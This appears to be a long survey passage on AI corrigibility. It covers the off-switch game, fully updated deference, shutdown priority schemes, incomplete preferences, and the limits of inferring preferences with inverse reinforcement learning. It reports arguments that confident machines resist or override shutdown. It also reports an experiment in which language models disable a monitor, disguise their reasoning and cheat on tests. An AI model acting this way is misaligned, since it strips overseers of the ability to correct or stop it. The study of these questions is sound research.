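In all these models, the machine's goal is to maximize the human's utility, and obedience matters only as a means to that goal. On that view, a machine that overrides a person's mistake is working as intended. Milli and colleagues argue that a self-driving car should give up control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident. Neth agrees that an assistant that bypasses Alice is in a clear sense acting rationally, and that its reasoning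 looks acceptable from the outside if its prior is reasonable.

Neth objects that the machine now needs a reasonable prior. Part of the appeal of preference uncertainty was that designers would not have to write down the right objective, because the machine would defer whenever it was wrong. If people can make mistakes, whether it defers depends on its prior, which is presumably just as hard to get right as the objective. Neth borrows an example from Russell, in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident that people would accept this but thinks they might answer wrongly, it will go ahead without asking. The calculation is the same as in the hotel example, except that this result can't be undone.

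A bad prior can lead a system to do the wrong thing even if the human makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes out of blocks and assumes that the person acts as if working alone. In one such case, if the robot initially assigns a probability above two thirds to the wrong shape, nothing the person does can stop it from completing that shape.

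The payoff the machine maximises may also not capture everything the person cares about. Garber and colleagues point out that avoiding shutdown could therefore be bad for the person even when it maximises that payoff. For example, people care about having their instructions respected. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to evading an order that expresses them. Counting disobedience as a harm in itself would make a machine less likely to override people, but it would still do so if it were confident enough.

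Researchers who consider this a defect look for ways to make a system defer no matter how confident it is. "Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty" proposes that a shutdown instruction always take priority over the machine's task, even when ignoring it would greatly benefit the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a scheme meant to preserve the machine's incentive to wait, whatever each side knows and however often the human errs. A car built this way would also obey the toddler's instruction to stop, unless its designers had decided beforehand whose instructions count. Deciding that beforehand seems easier than having the car estimate each passenger's error rate, since a parent could hold the switch.

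An occasional wrong override is tolerable in a hotel booking because the assistant is more useful overall. It is much harder to accept when the action is irreversible and one failure to defer could be catastrophic. Milli and colleagues want robots to eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but recommend that they err on the side of obedience until their models of people are more reliable.

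## What happens when the system has learned all it can, or learned from a wrong model?

In the off-switch game, a machine defers to people because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. This reason weakens as the machine learns more about them. That may be harmless if the machine ends up with the right picture of what people want, but if the picture is wrong, people will need to stop the machine when it has the least reason to let them.

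### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this the problem of fully updated deference. A fully updated machine has learned everything it can from the available evidence. Yudkowsky's article *updated deference* considers a machine with three candidate utility functions, where no outcome is close to the best for all three. The machine believes that people know which candidate is right and would pursue it fairly well on their own.

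Suppose the three candidates are equally likely, and the machine achieves a utility of 1 if it devotes itself to the right one and 0 if it devotes itself to a wrong one. If it picks one now, its expected utility is 1/3, and if it splits its effort equally, it gets 1/3 for certain. People would work towards the right candidate but, being less capable, would achieve only 0.6. That is still more than 1/3, so the machine would shut down and leave the work to them rather than act now.

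Suppose the machine starts on the first candidate anyway, sees people reaching for the off switch, and concludes that the first candidate is wrong. Acting immediately on one of the two remaining candidates is worth 0.5, still less than 0.6. But the machine can also stay on, find out which candidate is right, and then act. If the delay and any remaining errors reduce the result by 0.05, this is worth 0.95.

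| Option | Three candidates left | Two candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Act now on a guess or a mixture | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Shut down and let people take over | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Stay on, learn, then act | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Shutdown would beat continued learning only if learning reduced the result by more than 0.4. The machine can work this out at the start, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown while it is still uncertain. Yudkowsky supports this by pointing out that a Bayesian agent cannot expect its opinion to move in a particular direction, because its opinion would already have moved. If people can predict that the machine will eventually want to run things without them, a machine that reasons as well as they do can predict it too, and will act on that prediction now.

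Designers might try to make the machine believe that it can't learn the right objective by watching people. Yudkowsky argues that this also removes its reason to defer to them. The machine deferred because it believed people's behaviour would track the right objective, and if it does, the machine can learn from that behaviour. The machine will average over any uncertainty it can't resolve, and a machine with an averaged objective acts like one with a fixed objective.

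The figure of 0.6 may be too low. A comment on *updated deference* points out that people would probably continue to use AI after a shutdown, perhaps an improved version of the same machine. If they could achieve 0.97 that way, the machine should let them shut it down. But it would first have to trust its replacement, and it won't do so if it considers the planned improvement a mistake.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) works through a similar case in a longer off-switch game. The game lasts 100 rounds, and the machine has two possible actions, worth −1 and 1 each time. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. It would comply if there were only one round, but with 99 left, it might still discover that the other action is good, which could be worth up to 99. So it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round,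 and proposes the other action in the next.

The problem disappears if the human can also answer "wait" and the machine trusts the human to choose the right answer. A human who knows of a better action will say "wait", so the machine can infer from a shutdown order that nothing it could do is worth doing, and it defers. Even without the extra answer, the failure was mild, because the machine paused instead of taking the action the human had refused.

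### What Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about

Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in a short exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The blog post illustrates MIRI's argument with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine isn't sure which colour that is, so it asks, hears "red", and fills the universe with red paperclips. Being uncertain, asking, and learning from the answer didn't help, because the machine never considered that people might not want a universe of paperclips.

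Russell objected that nobody should give a machine such a prior, which assigns zero probability to everything except paperclips in a few colours. He would start from a weak prior that leaves many possibilities open. He also pointed out that "stay on and keep observing" is an action the machine can propose. He thought the machine should let people decide whether to allow this unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, in which case he saw no problem.

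Yudkowsky replied that the machine stops learning when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can foresee reaching that point. He expects that by then, any learning rule anyone can currently write down would have led to an average objective far from human values, with disastrous results.

Russell thought a small error would be tolerable. He argued that if the prior excludes the true utility function but includes one that would give people 99.9% of the achievable utility, they would still be much better off than through their own unaided efforts. That is true, but the 99.9% measures the result, and utility functions that look very similar can lead to very different results. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, leaving a few attributes out of an objective could drive people's utility arbitrarily low. Designers would need some assurance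 beyond the similarity of the functions that the outcome will be close to the best achievable.

Russell and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their tone suggests. Russell compared a rule for learning preferences to an algorithm for square roots, which is real progress even though it doesn't contain the root of any particular number. Yudkowsky accepted that a correct learning rule would be far simpler than a full description of human preferences, and that finding one would bring people closer to building a machine they would never need to stop. But he argued that if the rule were wrong, the machine would resist attempts to correct the rule, just as it would resist a change to a fixed objective.

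The researcher Ivan Vendrov has defended preference uncertainty by asking whether the machine in the three-candidate example does anything wrong. If one of the candidates is the true utility function, the machine gets people 0.95 instead of 0.6 by staying on, and they should be glad. They lose out only if the true utility function isn't on the list. In that case, if the outcomes the machine pursues are worth nothing to them, they get 0 when they could have had 0.6, though the machine still calculates an expected value of 0.95. Vendrov concludes that the trouble comes from a prior that excludes the truth. He accepts that a machine with a broad enough prior might be intractably hard to build, but considers that a separate problem.

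A small probability of being wrong about everything can make a large difference. Suppose the machine gives 1% to the possibility that none of its candidates is right and that staying on would be worth −1. It expects people to press the off switch 98% of the time in that case, and 2% of the time, by mistake, if staying on is good. When they press it, the 1% rises to

(0.01 × 0.98) / (0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 33%.

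Staying on is now worth about 0.67 × 0.95 − 0.33 × 1 ≈ 0.30, so the machine should shut down and let people achieve their 0.6. If it had started at zero instead of 1%, it would have stayed at zero however often they pressed the switch, and it would have attributed every press to human error. A comment published with *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives an everyday example of an AI system convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user begs for chocolate, the system concludes that the user is biased against admitting to such a plain taste.

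Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems from human feedback, replies that corrigibility was supposed to remove this dependence on the prior. Many researchers doubt that anyone can specify a learning procedure that would reach the right answer even with unlimited data, so they want machines to accept correction in case the procedure fails. Christiano thinks the problem of fully updated deference shows that preference uncertainty can't provide this protection. He allows that preference uncertainty might still be useful while machines are far from having learned all they can. He also understands Russell to hope that cognitive science might improve fast enough for the best available prior to always be good enough for the machines of the time.

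Everyone in this debate accepts that a machine would usually be right to keep learning if its prior includes the truth, and that it could become confidently wrong if its prior doesn't. According to Astral Codex Ten, they disagree about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell and Vendrov treat that as an error for designers to avoid when they choose the prior. Yudkowsky and Christiano expect designers to make the error, and want something that still works when they do. Their demand is the more reasonable one for an off switch, since people mostly need one when something else has gone wrong.

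### A sign error in the reward

A machine can also rule out the truth because of an ordinary programming mistake. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, models a machine that is properly uncertain about one feature of human preferences, θ, but may have the wrong formula for turning θ into a reward. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and people know its value. The machine can take a safe option, which is always worth 1, or a risky one, which is worth 2 − 52θ, meaning 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong and the machine calculates the risky option's worth as 2 + 52θ instead.

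The faulty machine values the risky option at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky option whatever people tell it about θ. In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and people lose 50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the expected utility. The other 95% contribute at most 1.45, so the total is at most −1.05. An off switch that the machine can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty formula gives it no reason to comply.

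Carey then considers a machine built to always obey a shutdown order. People can now ask for the safe option and shut the machine down if it chooses the risky one. They get a utility of 1 in the 90% of cases where the machine works and 0 in the rest, so their expected utility is 0.9.

The 10% chance of a sign error and the loss of 50 are illustrative, and the case for built-in shutdown depends on both. Without built-in shutdown, people would break even at about a 6% chance of a sign error, or about 0.6% if the possible loss were 500. As the possible loss grows, a smaller chance of error is enough to make the machine not worth running.

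The theorems about deference don't cover this machine, because they assume that its probabilities are the correct ones given its evidence. Its model is misspecified: its assumptions rule out the truth, so more data cannot lead to it. The machine could learn θ perfectly and still choose the disaster. Carey argues that to be safe from all such errors, a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that the calculations would be intractable. Designers would use approximations instead, which would also have to be free of serious mistakes. Carey would rather rely on one small module that engineers can verify. Such a module protects people only while the machine cannot avoid it, so it also matters whether the machine's goal gives it a reason to avoid the module.

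### Ranking correction above the task

Several researchers have designed machines whose willingness to accept correction doesn't depend on uncertainty about preferences. One approach is to train for it directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a mechanism of Christiano's in which training rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown, plausibly making corrigibility a stable result. Other designs change the structure of the goal.

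In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi gives the machine five separate scores, in this order of priority:

1. waiting for human approval
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding actions that close off other options
5. doing the task well.

The first score is +1 if the machine waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off. Designers weight the scores so that doing the task better can never make up for failing to wait, which is possible because the task score has an upper limit. The first score doesn't depend on the machine's confidence about human preferences, so a fully updated machine would still wait.

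Waiting for approval doesn't ensure a good result. Nayebi proves that a machine can be corrigible and still do harm on average, or be beneficial without being corrigible. His guarantee of a benefit assumes that people stop every action they expect to be worse than a shutdown, and that shutting down isn't harmful on average. The machine also has to learn to score itself on qualities like truthfulness, since nobody can write a perfect test for them. In the single-round version, his upper limit on the chance of a violation grows in proportion to the errors in this scoring and in the machine's planning.

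His guarantee for repeated decisions applies only if the machine discounts the future very steeply. It requires certain safety margins, which measure how strongly the weights favour obeying the rules, to be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest possible weighted task score. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, while M is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The machine must therefore value each round less than a ninth as much as the one before. The limit on the chance of a violation also grows more than ninefold with every additional round. An assistant that plans a project over several weeks is well outside this theorem, although the ranking might still work for it in practice.

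This design also leaves the machine unable to decide when asking is worthwhile. An assistant that was 95% sure its user wanted coffee did better by pouring it than by asking, but Nayebi's machine would ask anyway.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Alessio Benavoli and colleagues give strict priority only to the shutdown instruction. For everything else, their machine still relies on preference uncertainty to decide when to defer. They first show that an ordinary reward for obeying isn't enough, because the gains from enough tasks will outweigh any finite bonus. If a machine could gain at most 10 on a task by ignoring the instruction, a bonus of 11 for obeying would be sufficient. But if ignoring it let the machine complete three such tasks, it could gain up to 30. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 1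 is the same as infinity plus 2, so the machine could no longer tell a better job from a worse one.

Their solution is a lexicographic utility, which consists of two numbers that the machine compares in order. The first records whether the machine followed the shutdown instruction. The second measures how well it did the task, and the machine uses it only to choose between options with the same first number. No amount of success at the task can therefore outweigh disobeying the instruction.

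Benavoli and colleagues assume that people make mistakes about tasks but not about whether they want the machine off. They also assume the surroundings can cope with a sudden stop. Switching off an aeroplane's autopilot is safe if a qualified pilot is at the controls, but otherwise the aircraft needs another way to reach a safe state. Strict priority is harder to apply to vaguer rules. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a machine that put "do not kill" above everything might refuse to fetch coffee by car.

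The machine might not learn this ordering from examples of what people prefer. If the examples leave out the person's instructions, it will learn either that people generally like it to shut down or that they generally don't, whichever is more common in the data. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that designers build in the priority and let the machine learn only preferences about tasks. They leave open how to implement this in a real system.

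### Having no preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts by asking when an agent will care about its off switch. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* recounts, he assumes among other things that the agent's preferences are transitive, that they don't depend on which other options are available, and that the agent doesn't care whether it interferes with the switch, apart from the results. Such an agent decides whether to interfere by which result it prefers. Many agents will expect to do more good by continuing to run, so they will favour preventing shutdown.

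Thornley's own design avoids this by making the agent's preferences incomplete, so that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) describes the design as a decision procedure that compares only histories of the same length. For example, an assistant that files documents would prefer filing 20 documents to 10 if it runs for one hour, and 60 to 50 if it runs for three. It would have no preference between filing 20 in one hour and 50 in three.

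Having incomplete preferences differs from being indifferent. An indifferent assistant would choose the three-hour run as soon as it offered one more document, while an assistant with incomplete preferences would still prefer neither run. It also has no reason to spend effort avoiding shutdown, because for any length of run, that effort would leave it with fewer documents filed.

The agent cannot weigh a longer run against a shorter one, even where its users would want it to, and Hudson objects that this can make it perform worse. He also argues that the procedure doesn't ensure corrigibility, because it treats very small probabilities of continuing to run after a shutdown order as if they were certain. It compares histories of each length separately and ignores how likely each length is, so the agent could put effort into preparing for a future that will almost certainly never come.

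### Goals that accept updates

Hudson's alternative turns almost any goal into one under which the machine accepts changes, including shutdown. He first lets the machine refuse any update without penalty, so it gains nothing by going to any trouble to prevent updates. He then scores each action by the long-term reward the machine predicts under the original goal if it refuses updates, even if it actually accepts them, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The machine picks the action with the highest score and gives no other weight to what happens to its goal.

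Suppose the direct way of doing a task is worth 10 if no update interrupts it, and a slower way that prevents updates is worth 9. If an update is likely, the original goal favours the slower way unless the machine can refuse. With the transformed goal and a bonus of 0.1, the scores are:

| Way of doing the task | Refuse updates | Accept updates |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 10.1 |
| Slower, preventing updates | 9 | 9.1 |

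The machine would directly accept any update that arrives, even if it were completely certain of its goal. Hudson contrasts this with the off-switch game, in which the machine must already be trying to maximise a human's utility. He proves that transforming the original goal into a corrigible one doesn't reduce performance as long as no update arrives, and that no other corrigible goal would do better by the original goal's standards.

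The proof requires that the original goal places no value on its own survival, and that the machine's goal affects the world only through its actions. Preventing updates must also take at least a little effort, because otherwise the machine could do it for no particular reason. In complicated settings, designers would have to train a separate part of the system to predict rewards, and the result would depend on how good those predictions were.

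Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had to write code for tasks they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. They were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. When their goal was simply to pass and they were also told they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

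The models still cheated on about 92% of the tasks. This is expected because the design changes only how a machine responds to correction. The experiment also shows only that models can follow such a goal when someone describes it to them. Training a model to have the goal might give different results. Hudson notes that a machine could do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop. Whoever controls the channel for updates could also change a good goal into a bad one, so he wants to restrict who may use the channel and for what.

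## Can preferences be inferred from what people do?

The main method for learning preferences from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores each step of a task, and the machine searches for behaviour with a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's observed behaviour and infers their reward function from it. The system then uses the inferred function as its estimate of the person's utility function.

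In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) name Google Maps as the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of. Its developers used data from 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16–24%. Economists separately developed nearly the same mathematics to predict how people will respond to new policies. One team estimated Danish drivers' preferences from data collected when taxes on new cars were very high, then used the estimates to predict what would happen if the taxes fell.

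### An update by hand

As in the drinks example, the system updates its prior using a choice model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* describes this as inverting a model of decision-making. Unlike a choice of drink, most actions matter for their later results, so the choice model also has to cover those results.

Suppose a program watches someone play chess and considers two possibilities. Either the player wants to win, so a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, or the player wants to lose, and the values are reversed. The program starts 99% sure that the player wants to win. In each game, it sees the player choose once between a sound move, which wins 90% of the time, and a blunder, which wins 40% of the time. The other games end in a loss.

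For a player who wants to win, the sound move is worth 0.9 and the blunder 0.4. For one who wants to lose, they are worth 0.1 and 0.6. The gap is 0.5 either way. In the noisy choice model at a temperature of 0.25, the player picks the better move for their own goal with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. The player blunders, and Bayes' rule gives

P(wants to lose | blunder) = (0.01 × 0.88) / (0.01 × 0.88 + 0.99 × 0.12) ≈ 7%.

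A blunder in the next game raises this to about 36%, and a third blunder raises it to 80%. The program's arithmetic is correct, but the player is probably a beginner.

It could have assumed a weaker player. At a temperature of 5, which describes someone who moves almost at random, three blunders raise the probability only from 1% to about 1.3%. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this choice in simple grid worlds. With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed the demonstrator was less rational than they were. Slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality was generally safer than overestimating it.

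A higher temperature only allows for random errors, though. At any temperature, the model gives a player who wants to win a better than even chance of choosing the sound move. If a beginner falls for the same trap in almost every game, the probability the program assigns to their wanting to lose will approach 100%.

### What the player wants and how well they play

The program could try to learn the player's skill from the games too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle both questions. They describe a person as a pair, consisting of a reward function and a "planner". The planner is whatever turns the person's wants into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. A pair is compatible with the behaviour if it produces exactly that behaviour. At least three pairs are compatible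 with a player who always blunders:

| Reading | What the player wants | How the player chooses | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poor player | To win | Falls for the trap every time | Blunder |
| A perfect player | To lose | Finds the best way to lose | Blunder |
| A player with no goal | Nothing | Makes this move whatever is at stake | Blunder |

Watching more games won't help, because the three readings predict the same move in all of them. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more data wouldn't solve the problem.

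The potential damage is large. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function that fits the observed behavior and under which its result falls short of the best achievable by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well, but simplicity can't distinguish a person's wants from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann explain behaviour with a pair: what a person wants and how they pursue it. They measure the pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both halves turns a poor player who wants to win into one who wants to lose but pursues every goal backwards. The behaviour is unchanged, and the program is only about two minus signs longer.

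Some useless pairs are also among the simplest. Once a program reproduces someone's behaviour, a few extra lines turn it into a description of a person who has no goals and just behaves that way, or of a perfectly rational person whose only wish is to do exactly what they do. A realistic description has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security number, can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make the realistic pair more complex than the useless ones, but they offer this only as a conjecture because nobody has a formal definition of a realistic pair. The argument about reversing both halves doesn't depend on this conjecture.

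*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, by Armstrong, gives a plainer version of this argument. Readers objected that a little common sense rules out the absurd interpretations. One had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, which seemed reason enough to reject the theory that they always act against their own goals. Armstrong agreed that assuming people aren't always irrational excludes that theory, but replied that a vast number of other reward functions would remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that excluding them all would amount to writing the right one by hand.

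The reader is right that a weak assumption removes some of the worst errors with almost no effort. Nobody in the exchange showed how far the remaining candidates could be from what the person wants. People infer one another's wants fairly well, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they include a view of what counts as a mistake.

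### Beliefs and circumstances

Behaviour also depends on what people believe. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand whose opponent is betting very confidently. She may call because she wants the money and thinks the odds favour her, or because she wants to flatter her opponent by losing to him and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand.

Rawat and Rust make the same point by counting. If a situation has ten possible states with three actions in each, a complete record of how often a person takes each action contains 20 independent numbers. By their count, describing the person's rewards, beliefs and patience takes 321. Researchers therefore have to make assumptions about some of these to infer the rest. One study assumed that professional tennis players want to win their service games, and could then infer how likely the players thought each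 serve direction was to succeed.

Even if the observer knows the person's beliefs and how they choose, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Someone who presses a lift button every morning may like reaching the fifth floor or may like pressing buttons. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, for the standard choice models, this ambiguity is harmless as long as the system uses what it learned in the same environment. Good results aren't guaranteed in a new environment, such as one where the lift is broken, because an assistant that wrongly inferred a liking for buttons would keep pressing the button.

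Observing the person in a second environment, such as on the day the lift is broken, can help show whether they like an action or its result. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments determines their rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that the observer has the right model of how the person makes choices. A second environment can't show whether someone who loses a game is a poor player who wants to win or a perfect player who wants to lose, because that depends on which choice model is right.

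### When the choice model is wrong

Every choice model in use is too simple, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate found that the standard models tolerate some kinds of error but are very sensitive to others. A slightly wrong assumption about how a person discounts the future, or about what their actions lead to, can make the inferred reward function badly wrong.

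Discounting errors are dangerous partly because they compound. Suppose someone is indifferent between a treat today and a benefit in 50 weeks. The later benefit must be worth about 1.7 treats if each week of delay reduces its value by 1%, but 13 treats if each week reduces it by 5%. Most methods also assume the same percentage reduction every week, but psychologists have found that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

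A close fit to the data doesn't show that the inferred preferences are correct. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the noisy model can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. If people don't choose the way the model assumes, it still returns a well-defined reward function, but that function may not reflect their preferences.

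People's mistakes can help a system infer their preferences if it models those mistakes correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, showed that an irrational person can reveal more about their preferences than a perfectly rational one. For example, a rational person who prefers coffee to tea always picks coffee, however slight the preference. Someone who follows the noisy choice model at a known temperature picks coffee more often the more they prefer it, so how often they pick tea reveals how strong their preference is.

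*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) finds the same contrast for people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. If the system assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks toward zero, it can learn which option is best, but there is no general guarantee that it can learn how good the others are. A viewer who settles on thrillers might like comedies nearly as much or hate them. If the person instead keeps making noisy choices, based on estimates of each option's value that approach the truth, the system can recover the full reward function from how often they choose each option.

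Some biases cannot be detected from a record of choices. Suppose a diner remembers half of their good meals as bad. A restaurant that serves a good meal 80% of the time will seem to them to do so only 40% of the time. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved that a person with this bias makes exactly the same pattern of choices as an unbiased person in a world where the success rates really are lower. Classifiers given up to 800 choices per simulated person did no better than guessing at telling the two apart.

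Confirmation bias, which leads people to discount evidence against what they already believe, is easier to detect by intervening. In simulations, the observer made a favoured option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users gave up on it, while strongly biased ones kept choosing it. The observer could tell them apart within 16 rounds if it dictated their choices during the test, and within 27 if it let them choose freely. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real users, and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. The test would also fail on the forgetful diner. It is still not known whether confirmation bias can be detected just by watching.

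### The easy goal inference problem

To isolate the difficulty that remains without practical obstacles, Christiano imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it wide open.

People want machines that make better decisions than they do, so a machine has to distinguish the behaviour it should keep from the behaviour it should correct. The table would be enough if the goal were to imitate the person, but a program that copied the beginner perfectly would blunder in every game. To play better on the beginner's behalf, a program must treat the blunders as mistakes. Tests of predictive accuracy can't show that they are mistakes, because all three readings in the table predict them equally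 well.

Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but that gives no guidance on inferring preferences from behaviour. Christiano thinks that describing how people depart from rational pursuit of their goals may be as hard as fully describing their behaviour. He accepts that inference works in narrow domains, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Driving from one place to another is such a domain, which fits the success of Google Maps, but designing a city or running a company probably isn't. He also suspects that cognitive scientists may eventually find that the question has no well-defined answer, which could also be true if people have no settled preferences.

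### More kinds of evidence

In the methods described so far, the machine mostly observes people. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats demonstrations, comparisons, pushing a robot away and switching it off all as choices, often implicit ones, that provide evidence about the person's reward function. For example, someone who pushes a robot's arm aside has chosen to do so rather than let it continue. The system can then use Bayes' rule to combine the evidence from all of these choices.

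Asking people to compare outcomes helps separate their goals from their skill. A beginner who can't find the winning move can still say which of two finished games had the result they prefer. People can still misjudge the results, however. The system also has to know which alternatives the person had, since choosing tea is no evidence of preferring it to coffee if the coffee had run out.

People often judge an AI system's work without seeing all of it, so their feedback depends on what they believe happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a condition under which the feedback still determines the true value of what the system did. Designers must know how the person's beliefs relate to the feedback, and any two sets of preferences that would produce the same feedback must also give the same true value. If the condition fails, some ambiguity remains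 no matter how much feedback people give.

Corrections and questions can show whether a person doesn't care about something or just wasn't paying attention to it. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) asks for extra demonstrations that focus on features the person seems to have neglected. It assumes people attend more carefully to those features in the new demonstrations. If someone first moves a cup without regard to a nearby laptop, but keeps it well away when asked to think about the laptop, the robot can attribute the earlier behaviour to inattention.

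The chess player's words can show whether they want to win or lose, provided that people usually mean what they say. Without that assumption, speech is just another kind of behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. A perfect player who wanted to lose might also want to hide it. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about personal records. If two possible situations produce the same records but call for different actions, any method that uses only the records will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Reliable statements of preference, interventions or well-founded assumptions can distinguish the two situations.

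### Assumptions from psychology

Cognitive science can supply some of these assumptions. Evans and colleagues extended this kind of inference to people who are ignorant of relevant facts or inconsistent over time. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as planners who search only a limited way ahead, act, and then plan again. The paper's system can infer someone's goal even from a plan that fails.

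This assumption makes the pattern of the chess player's blunders informative. A beginner who looks two moves ahead will fall into deep traps but avoid most shallow ones, whereas a perfect player who wanted to lose would fall into both. Some evidence suggests that such models capture real differences in skill. MIT News reported in 2024 that one model of human behaviour matched measures of chess players' strength. But a player with no goal could still produce any pattern of moves, so the program also has to assume that people have goals.

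The program can only allow for limitations that someone has thought to include. Researchers have tried to learn the choice model from data instead, but Skalse and Abate report that one such attempt ran into significant practical difficulties. Psychology also can't supply some of the necessary assumptions. An experiment can measure how steeply someone discounts a benefit a year away, but it can't show whether an assistant should correct for that impatience or respect it.

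## What if people have no settled preferences to find?

Christiano suspects that "what does this person want?" may have no well-defined answer. That would be a problem for preference uncertainty, which assumes there is one. The drinks assistant gave coffee a probability of 0.7 and tea 0.3, and its user already wanted one of the two before it asked. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, distinguishes being unsure which utility function a person has from being unsure whether they have one at all. Assistance games allow only for the first kind of uncertainty. But a person may be unable to rank some options, may form preferences only while choosing, or may come to want different things over time, perhaps because of the machine.

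### Options that a person cannot rank

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, a person either prefers one or values them equally. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called this assumption "very dubious", as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recount in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Robert Aumann, who worked out the first systematic theory without completeness in 1962, found the assumption hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose.

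*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who can stay in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better. Like Thornley's document-filing assistant, she isn't indifferent between the options, so a slightly better job offer abroad would probably not help her decide.

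A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences like hers. Option x is at least as good as option y exactly when

u(x) ≥ u(y) for every utility function u in the set.

If the functions disagree about two options, she has no preference between them. Suppose her set contains one function that gives most weight to freedom and one that gives most weight to security:

| Option | Freedom function | Security function | Average at 50% each |
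|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Move | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Move to a better job | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |

Both functions rank moving to the better job above moving without it. They differ on whether staying is better than each of these options, so she has a preference in only one of the three pairs.

Suppose a system treats the two functions as rival hypotheses about what she wants and gives each a probability of 50%. Moving for the better job then has the highest average score, followed by staying and then moving without it, even though she still can't say whether she would rather take that job or stay. Other probabilities can change the order, but the system always produces a ranking, sometimes with ties, because it gives every option a single number.

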